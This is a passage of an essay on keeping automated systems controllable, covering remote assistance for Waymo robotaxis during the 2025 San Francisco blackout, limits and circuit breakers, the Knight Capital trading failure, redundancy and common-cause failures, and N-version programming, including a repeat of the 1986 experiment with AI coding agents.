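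The test used robots with different abilities but the same interface. If the formula is right, activity time divided by fan-out should be the same for all of them, because this ratio reflects the effort of using the interface. Olsen and Wood concluded that the formula described much of what happened, but the real relationships were more complicated. One reason is that interaction time varies. It includes deciding which robot needs attention next, recalling that robot's situation, working out what to do and giving the command. Choosing among robots takes longer when there are more of them, so adding robots reduces the number that the formula allows.

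*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in these experiments, although Olsen and Wood expected the number to depend heavily on the task. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimated the fan-out people achieved. They distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's actual ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the less accurate the operator's estimate, the further the achieved fan-out falls below that limit. A company may therefore gain little from improving its robots if operators keep checking them as often as before.

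A person working at full fan-out has no spare time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in a simulation that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. Even when the average workload is low, several machines may need the operator at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from trials with a single robot, that one operator shared among ten robots would be busy between 8.5 and 31 percent of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

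### Seventy people for 3,000 robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a much higher ratio than eight to one. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. When it is unclear how a car should proceed, its driving software sends a request, and an assistant replies with information or advice that the software may use or reject.

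This combines delegation with reporting by exception, and the software determines what counts as an exception. If the software misclassifies a situation with high confidence, an assistant may never see it.

Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often the cars need help, as well as on the ratio. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often this happens, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The figures in the following illustration are therefore assumptions.

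Suppose an assistant takes 30 seconds to handle each request, so 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, an average of 50 requests arrive each minute and keep 25 assistants busy. As long as the cars need help for unrelated reasons, the number of busy assistants varies around 25 with a standard deviation of 5. Seventy is nine standard deviations above the average, so a queue will practically never form.

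If 200 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute and reaches 1,800 after half an hour. A car that joins the end will then wait about 13 minutes (1,800 divided by 140). Even if demand immediately falls back to 50 a minute, the assistants will need another 20 minutes to catch up.

A real queue would grow more slowly, because a waiting car sends no further requests. Suppose 800 of the cars are in a district without power and need advice after every five minutes of driving, while the other 2,200 need it once an hour. The wait then levels off at about two minutes, with some 300 cars in the queue at any moment. It levels off only because so many cars have stopped moving, and the calculation does not count the cars stuck behind them.

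### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals had failed by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal. The assistants took longer to respond, and some cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or recall them to their depots. It resumed service in most areas the next day. Waymo's *Autonomously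 navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and attributes the backlog to a "concentrated spike" in requests.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The figure in the filing is for stops, and some cars stopped more than once, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says the total also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In about sixty cases, someone had to retrieve the car.

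In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city identified 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One immobilized Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine's route to a burning building, and others held up public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

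So the same event had overloaded both the remote assistants and the hotline meant to let the city bypass them. The alert finally reached a higher level, much as Beer recommended, but outside the company's own channels, when Mayor Daniel Lurie telephoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately, as Lurie recounts in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

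The queue of requests does not explain all of the disruption. Firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo blocking traffic there, before the 5 p.m. surge. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, because stopping new rides did not clear the cars already in the street.

Still, the surge shows why staffing for average demand is not enough. Pooling assistants works when cars need help for unrelated reasons, since few will need it in the same minute, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars need help at once. In the illustration, handling 200 requests a minute would take at least 100 assistants, 75 of whom would be idle in an average minute on a normal day. The alternatives are to call in reserves quickly, make the requests unnecessary or make waiting harmless.

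Waymo's main changes reduce the need for requests. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they need fewer confirmations. One judgement about a district thus replaces hundreds about single junctions. This seems the most promising remedy for such a surge, and it both amplifies and attenuates. However, a person no longer looks at each junction, where a police officer may be directing traffic by hand. The remedy also helps only with blackouts or other events that somebody has prepared for.

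The company also told city supervisors at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline dispatchers more training and introduced a form of triage. KQED reported that the company's representatives could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. According to SFCTA, they declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

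### Waymo's defence and its critics

In its filing, Waymo called the outage a novel challenge and said that its cars recognized and handled dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. It saw no safety or reliability issue from the event that the Commission needed to address in its rulemaking. The confirmation checks dated from the service's early days, when the company had chosen to be especially cautious. At the March hearing, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that the company analyses demand in detail and can add assistants to match it. Waymo also said that its cars had 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco.

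The crash figure is relevant because a car that stops in uncertain situations may well be safer than one that keeps driving. But crash statistics leave out delays, such as a patient waiting an extra 40 minutes for an ambulance. Jain's assurance is harder to reconcile with what happened in December, when response times lengthened for almost an hour before the company suspended service.

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars got into difficulty. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that ensure backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises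 Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, both think companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. SFMTA also asked for emergency plans that scale with the fleet. Even if a company doubles its assistants along with its cars, keeping the average workload the same, twice as many cars can block the streets at once.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of assistants alone would cause. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, an assistant may have to free one particular car first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

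Smith also questions whether the industry's "level 4" label fits a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, which a human driver would not do. A level 4 car is supposed to reach a safe condition without a person's help, while a level 3 car relies on someone to take over. The dispute depends largely on whether stopping in a traffic lane counts as a safe state. If it does, a slow reply from an assistant only causes a delay; otherwise the reply is part of the safety system, and the company has to guarantee how quickly it will come, even in the worst conditions.

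A remote assistant's advice can also be wrong, even when it arrives promptly. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo vehicle that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Waymo's software can reject bad advice, but it did not in this case.

From 1 July 2026, California law requires companies that operate autonomous vehicles to staff a telephone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Three days later, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks, and Waymos were again part of the gridlock. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Lurie blamed them for much of the disruption and cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks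 tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on lessons from the event.

Adding more remote assistants would not have solved some of the recent problems with robotaxis. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a string of incidents in which cars stalled, ran out of battery and needed towing. Congressman Kevin Mullin responded on 28 July by proposing federal standards intended to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

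Some residents would rather keep the cars off the streets during large events. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that this might work temporarily in some situations but could not be a permanent solution, because people such as hospital staff and night cleaners still have to travel. The state has since imposed a broader restriction, ordering Waymo on 17 November 2026 to stop driving on California's freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports. Such an order reduces the variety of situations the cars can meet, instead of adding people to deal with them.

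## When does limiting the system keep it controllable?

Ashby used a tortoise and a fencer to illustrate the difference between blocking disturbances and responding to each one. The tortoise relies on its shell, a *passive* regulator that blocks attacks, as the order to keep Waymo's cars off freeways blocks disturbances. The fencer, an *active* regulator, wears no armour, so he has to watch his opponent closely and meet each attack with a suitable parry. His defence must therefore be as complex and mobile as the attack. If both survive, their essential variables, such as blood volume, stay within normal limits, much as if nobody had attacked.

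A limit on an automated system works like the shell. It keeps the system away from difficult situations, or prevents it from doing things that somebody would then have to correct. How much this helps depends on which disturbances it removes. In this table of Ashby's, shown with its columns reordered, R wants the outcome *a*:

| | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | a | d | b | a |
| **2** | a | d | a | d |
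| **3** | a | a | d | a |
| **4** | a | b | d | b |
| **5** | b | a | d | d |

R needs two moves, α against rows 1 to 4 and β against row 5, and has to see whether D has played 5. One of Ashby's exercises supposes that D never plays 5. R can then play α every time without looking, so the limit removes the need for both information and a second move. If the limit instead ruled out rows 1, 2 and 3, R would still need both moves, because only α works against 4 and only β works against 5. Ruling out one awkward situation can therefore save an operator more work than ruling out several easy ones. But if D plays 5 after all, an R who has stopped looking will play α and get *b*.

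### Four kinds of limit

Some limits concern where and when a system may run. A driverless vehicle has an *operational design domain*, the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in 2026, requires manufacturers to identify this domain and certify that their vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving autonomously outside it. Manufacturers must also list conditions that the vehicles cannot handle reliably and describe how the system recognizes bad weather, which is harder to detect than a boundary on a map. Heavy trucks may use only specified routes that are legal for their size and weight, and must mostly keep off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less.

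The manufacturer proposes the domain, but public officials can narrow it. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department may restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or permitted weather when safety requires it. Local emergency officials can also send one message declaring a temporary no-entry zone, instead of instructing dozens of cars separately. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles.

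Other limits restrict what a system may do. An *interlock* makes an action impossible until some condition holds. Railway signal boxes have had interlocks since the nineteenth century. Where two lines merge, a signalman with one signal on each line could otherwise set four combinations of red and green. The interlocking between the levers stops him from setting both signals to green, so he cannot send two trains onto the same track at once, even if he is tired. Software permissions work similarly. For example, they can allow an AI agent to read a database but not delete it.

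Permissions are harder to enforce when they depend on a reason. California's heavy driverless trucks may take an alternate route only if they need to keep moving for safety, not for a commercial reason. A mechanical control can't enforce that distinction, so somebody has to judge why the truck needs the other route.

A third kind of limit controls how much a system does, or how fast. Air traffic managers set a capacity for each sector of airspace. When they expect more flights than that, they delay departures or reroute some aircraft. Controllers then have fewer aircraft to handle at once, though each still needs as much attention as before. In share trading, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital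 thresholds, have a clearly wrong price or size, or look like duplicates.

Finally, a *circuit breaker* stops a system when a measurement crosses a threshold. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes, unless it is already late in the day. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The 7 percent breaker stopped the market on four days in March 2020. A circuit breaker works even if nobody has diagnosed the cause of the problem, and it gives people time to look for it.

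However, people who expect a circuit breaker to trigger may change their behaviour. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had ended trading early on two of its first four days. Its securities regulator concluded that the breaker had increased selling because investors hurried to sell before the next halt.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. On 1 August of that year, a software fault cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the regulator's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

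The fault was in a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on after that, it would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

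In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of Knight staff e-mails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Staff could have used that hour and a half to find the fault before it cost Knight any money.

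When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but this information did not reach the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

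Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but the account holding them contained several kinds of trade, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. The account had a $2 million limit, which it exceeded within the first second if the positions grew evenly and all passed through it. However, the limit was not connected to the router. The screen staff were watching did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

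Knight's technology staff tried to find the problem while the router was still sending orders. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This exposed the old code, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well. Undoing the latest change is often sensible, and it would have helped if the new code had been at fault. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whichever code was at fault, but Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do so.

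The SEC's order identifies several missing controls. Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have revealed the excess. It could also have set a firm-wide capital threshold and automatically blocked new orders once it was reached. Neither control depends on anyone remembering that Power Peg exists. At the average pace, Knight would have reached a $300 million threshold in about two minutes and, if losses grew in proportion to the positions, would have lost around $20 million.

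Knight had other limits. One of its trading groups had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies that lost too much. The router also had a price cap, but it did not cover opening-auction orders received before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the trouble. A market-wide circuit breaker probably would not have helped either, because Knight was buying some shares and selling others in similar amounts, with little net effect on an index.

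The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk kept using test data from a weekend exercise when the market reopened. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight had reacted narrowly to such events, making changes designed to prevent the exact problem from recurring. Each of these changes removed one row from Ashby's table. A limit on the firm's total exposure also covers events that nobody has thought of.

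The market access rule already required such a limit. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the rule, but its review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

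### Removing the response that an emergency needs

Limits can also remove responses that somebody will need. In the table above, R could lose γ and δ without harm, because α gives *a* wherever they do, but R needs β because it is the only answer to 5. In a year when 5 never occurs, R might play only α, and someone checking the records for unnecessary moves would find that β was never used.

In Chin and colleagues' example, the heater that never runs at full power has the same weakness. In a severe blizzard, the limit keeps it from providing enough heat, even though it could at full power.

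One remedy is to write exceptions. California requires driverless vehicles to obey traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to make their occupants or other road users safer. For example, a car could cross a solid line to avoid a fallen tree. But the exception brings back some of the variety that the rule removed, because the software has to decide when the exception applies, and an investigator may have to judge afterwards whether the software decided correctly.

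A limit can sometimes avoid this problem by blocking only actions that add to the danger. If Knight's capital threshold had blocked every order, the firm could not have sold the shares it had bought by mistake. A better threshold would block orders that increase the firm's exposure and allow those that reduce it.

### Who has to wait?

A full hospital ward that accepts no more patients protects its staff and the patients already there. Those it turns away may have to board, or wait in the emergency department, where they take up beds and attention that the next arrivals need. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, describes how hospital units manage their own risk of being overwhelmed in ways that sometimes leave other units less able to adapt. He calls this working at cross-purposes, meaning that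 each group does well by its own goals but makes it harder for others to do their jobs.

Robotaxis that stop in the street also pass the problem to the traffic behind them. Such a transfer can still be worthwhile. When a sector of airspace is full, passengers wait at the gate so that controllers don't have too many aircraft to handle at once. The passengers lose time, but they are safe, and the airport usually has room for them. A no-entry zone for robotaxis may also be worthwhile if the surrounding streets can take the extra cars. Whoever sets a limit should therefore find out who will take on the extra work or delay, and whether they can handle it.

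### A stop needs somewhere safe to stop

An aircraft can wait safely at the gate, but one that circles in the air uses fuel and still needs a controller's attention. Traffic managers therefore prefer to hold flights before take-off. Other limits should also take effect at the last point where the system can safely wait, which may be well before the trouble begins.

Driverless cars are difficult to keep within their limits because conditions can change during a journey. A car that must not drive in snow can stay in its depot if snow is already falling. If the snow starts during a journey, the car leaves its operating domain even if it is still on its planned route. Switching off at once would leave it in the middle of the road, so it has to keep driving in the snow for a while.

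California's rules deal with this by requiring manufacturers to describe what their vehicles will do. A driver, in the car or at a remote station, may take over. Otherwise, the car may move a safe distance from the traffic lanes, or continue until it reaches a place where it can make a controlled stop. Regulators call the result a *minimal risk condition*, a more cautious name than "safe state". When the driving system fails, the car has to leave the traffic lanes only "to the extent practicable". On a bridge or in a tunnel, it may have to stop in a traffic lane.

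Disconnecting a trading router stops it from sending new orders but does nothing about the trades it has already made. Even if Knight had disconnected its router after five minutes, it would still have owned shares whose prices could fall before it sold them. Investors have a similar problem during a market halt, when they have time to think but cannot sell.

### How much freedom should a subsystem have?

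The delivery company had to weigh its drivers' freedom to deal with problems against the risk that they would depart from its wishes. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a subsystem's variety and its alignment with its controller's goals. If the rules enforce near-perfect alignment, the subsystem may be unable to adapt to unexpected events.

Extra variety can also change the goals. Someone who becomes rich can meet their old goals more easily, but they may also begin to want things they had never considered. Similarly, if a company gives its drivers or software more power, they may try to do things that its existing rules don't cover.

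Too little freedom can also lead to loss of control. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's *control paradox*, in which keeping control of a larger goal requires giving up control of some details. For example, if managers dictate every step to a group of researchers, the researchers may follow the instructions exactly and still not solve the problem. Chin and colleagues therefore expect the balance between freedom and constraint to need constant adjustment. A controller has to monitor how the subsystem copes as well as whether it obeys.

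The trade-off is common but not universal, and Chin and colleagues say only that it applies often. The railway interlock makes the signalman safer and takes away nothing he needs, because two green signals at a junction are never right. But other actions, such as a truck's detour or a very large sell order, are right in some situations and wrong in others, so a fixed rule will sometimes allow a harmful action or forbid a useful one. Doing better requires information about the situation and somebody or something to judge it, as the fencer's work does.

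### Room to adapt

A limit also depends on somebody foreseeing roughly where the trouble will be. Woods argues that people are usually too confident about this. Every system has a range of conditions it can handle, and the edge of that range is uncertain and keeps moving. A *brittle* system performs well inside its range but collapses suddenly when events push it past the edge. Woods calls the opposite *graceful extensibility*, the ability to stretch when this happens by bringing in new resources, changing priorities or working differently.

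On this view, the remaining capacity to respond matters most. *Saturation* occurs when current demands have used up all of it. Even an ordinary disturbance may then cause a collapse. Woods (2019) adds that the capacity to adapt has to exist before a disruption occurs. The staff who built Knight's router may well have had the skill to shut it down, but the incident was producing 1,500 trades a second, which left little time to work out who should decide.

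Woods's examples of good practice include companies that run large computer systems and accept small failures, even at busy times, to learn from them. Their staff practise noticing problems, coordinating, stopping failures from spreading and choosing which functions to save. Afterwards they study what happened without assigning blame. They expect the next failure to be different, so they train general skills, whereas Knight's checklist guarded against a repeat of the last failure.

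A limit set below what operators can handle keeps some of their capacity spare. Suppose a team of air traffic controllers can handle at most 15 aircraft and its managers limit the sector to 12. If the sector is full when a storm closes a neighbouring one and three aircraft divert into it, the team can still handle them all. With a limit of 15, the same storm would leave the team with 18 aircraft, more than it could handle.

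Spare capacity is hard to defend because it looks like waste on most days. A manager who sees the team handling 12 aircraft comfortably may want to raise the limit. Woods also points out that systems fail less often than expected from their design, because people keep adapting to make up for its shortcomings. Since these adaptations usually work, others may not notice that they were needed, and may cut the staff or time that made them possible.

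Much of the evidence for this argument comes from case studies of organizations that adapted or failed to adapt. These studies make it plausible that a system with no slack will eventually meet something it cannot handle, but the manager of a particular sector cannot use them to determine whether three spare places are enough.

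## When does redundancy make control safer?

A team of air traffic controllers with three spare places can handle a sudden rush of aircraft. The spare places do not help if the team's radar fails. In that case, the team needs a second radar that can do the first one's job.

Suppose a chemical plant has two shutdown systems, which engineers call *channels*. Either can stop the process alone, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Adding a second channel that is no more reliable than the first therefore makes a failed shutdown a thousand times less likely.

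The *beta-factor model*, which reliability engineers developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s, corrects this figure for common-cause failures. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from causes that disable every channel at once, such as a flood or a design mistake. The rest strike the channels separately. If p is the chance that a channel fails on demand, then

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

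With β at 10 percent, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times the rate given by simple multiplication.

A third identical channel makes it less likely that every channel will fail independently, but it doesn't reduce failures from a shared cause. Total failures fall only from 100.8 to 100.0 per million demands. Halving β, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause, would bring the total down to about 51 with only two channels. The money for a third channel would therefore be better spent on putting the two existing ones in different buildings or buying them from different makers.

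The model is crude because a real flood may disable only two of three channels. β is also hard to estimate because common-cause failures are rare. In *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, a literature review, Watson and Edwards (1979) found that engineers generally struggled to assess how much such failures affect safety systems. Still, a rough estimate of β is more realistic than assuming it is zero, as simple multiplication does.

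### Voting and standby

The connection between the channels also matters. If either of two channels can shut the plant down, a shutdown fails only when both do, but a false alarm in either one stops production. Many plants therefore use three channels and act when two agree. Leaving common causes aside, and supposing that each channel also gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days, the two arrangements compare as follows:

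| | Missed shutdowns per million demands | False shutdowns per million days |
|---|---|---|
| **Either of two** | 1 | 2,000 |
| **Two out of three** | 3 | 3 |

Common causes would add about 100 missed shutdowns to both rows, which makes the difference between 1 and 3 unimportant.

In a voting system, all the channels run all the time, and the majority overrules a wrong answer even if nobody has noticed the error. A standby channel waits until something detects that the main channel has failed. If two independent channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and the detector and switch work 99 times in 100, the system fails about 11 times per million demands instead of once. A main channel that produces plausible wrong answers may never trigger the switch.

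Constantly comparing the results of two channels reveals when they disagree, but not which one is right. This is enough if the system can switch to a safe state. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, two different programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. The Boeing 737 MAX's original flight-control software relied on a single sensor, so it had no second reading to compare. Voting among sensors doesn't help when all of an aircraft's airspeed probes ice up together.

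### A backup that read the same flight plan

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the UK's air traffic control company, NATS, could no longer process flight plans automatically. The independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, which published its final report in November 2024, traced the failure to one valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

The route passed Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in Normandy, two waypoints with the same code, DVL. The software had to extract the part of the route that crossed UK airspace. The point where the aircraft would leave that airspace was missing from the airline's original list, so the software searched the list for the next point, DVL, and found the one in North Dakota instead of the one in Normandy. The aircraft now seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software had no instructions for this, so it shut itself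 down to avoid passing false data to controllers.

The backup then took over, received the same plan and failed in the same way. Both had stopped within 20 seconds. For this kind of fault β is 1, because all computers running the same software fail when given the same input. The problem had not shown up in the roughly 15 million plans the software had processed since 2018.

NATS had about four hours of flight data stored, which gave its engineers some time. Staff could also enter plans by hand, but only a small fraction of the usual number, so NATS restricted traffic before the stored data ran out. The senior engineer on call was working from home, could not do the full restart remotely, and took about an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not ask the manufacturer, Frequentis, for help until more than four hours after the failure. Automatic processing resumed about six hours after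 it stopped. Airlines needed days to recover, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

The shutdown protected controllers from false data. Setting aside the one puzzling plan for a person to examine and processing the rest would also have protected them, and would have kept traffic moving.

### Would different software have failed differently?

An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write the backup and the main program. In *N-version programming*, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system chooses among their outputs by vote. Its advocates usually assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

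Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the results against those of a program they trusted. Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

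Some of the shared faults were subtle. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they make at one of them. They do if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities, so the students had not simply copied from their neighbours.

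Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 how this can happen without any contact between programmers. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with chance θ². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The versions fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally difficult. Suppose instead that one input in 100 is hard, a tenth of versions fail on it, and none fail on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs, and a pair fails together once in 10,000. Even though the programmers have only the problem in common, the result is the same as with a β of 10 percent.

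Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the argument to teams that use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be zero or negative if one team finds easy what the other finds hard. This is the best theoretical argument for deliberately making versions different instead of just keeping the programmers apart.

### The argument over diverse versions

Algirdas Avizienis, who had pioneered N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. They called its programming process casual and argued that a stricter one would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiments had never tested independence, and that the UCLA specification had prescribed so much of the design that the programs had less room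 to differ.

A NASA experiment supported the critics, one of whom was on the team. Its 20 programs did not fail independently either. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*, Eckhardt and colleagues noted that redundant hardware works because parts wear out at different times, whereas software fails because of design faults that every version may share.

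The same data show that voting helped. Knight and Leveson's versions failed on average 700 times per million inputs, and groups of three failed about 40 times. If versions with the same failure rates had failed independently, groups of three would have failed about once. Voting reduced failures by a factor of more than 17, rather than the several hundred expected under independence. Knight and Leveson objected to trusting the method for extreme reliability, though they had never claimed it was useless. They asked whether the same money would buy more safety if spent on testing or mathematical verification.

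An airliner's most critical failures should occur less than once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish that diverse software versions fail independently at that level of reliability. An engineer can reasonably use diverse versions as an additional precaution, but cannot multiply their failure rates together to show that an aircraft is safe enough.

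Cost used to be the main practical objection to writing several versions of a program, and AI has largely removed it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a version that passed the entry test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

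Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups, and they conclude that the technique is useful for engineers. Most of this improvement came from outvoting a few bad programs, one of which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, typically on about 419 inputs, and many single versions failed on the same number. The main shared fault, which lets two faulty programs outvote a correct one, was again geometrical. Many agents drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which can be much smaller if the points are nearly in line.

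### More guards, less security?

Unlike machines, people in a redundant system know about one another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure, and described three ways in which redundancy can backfire.

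An added part can destroy the others, which Sagan calls a common-mode error. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his illustration of an aircraft on which 40 percent of engine failures, such as fires, take out all the other engines. If each engine fails once in 1,000 flights and the aircraft can fly on one, a single-engine version crashes once in 1,000 flights. A second engine lowers the rate to 0.8 crashes per 1,000 flights, but a third raises it to 1.2. An extra channel in the beta-factor model was just not worth its cost, whereas the third engine makes a crash more likely, because each engine adds its own chance of a fire. Similarly, hiring more guards at a nuclear site makes it more likely that one of them secretly works for the attackers.

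People may also do less because they expect others to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking. Or they may *overcompensate*, taking more risk because they feel safe. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in unusual cold. The critical joint had two O-rings. Managers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, stopped supporting a launch delay when a NASA official reminded them that the second ring would seal if the first did not. They overlooked the possibility that cold would stiffen both. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead that NASA's rules and culture had gradually made deviations seem normal. The two accounts are compatible, since faith in a backup can make a deviation seem acceptable.

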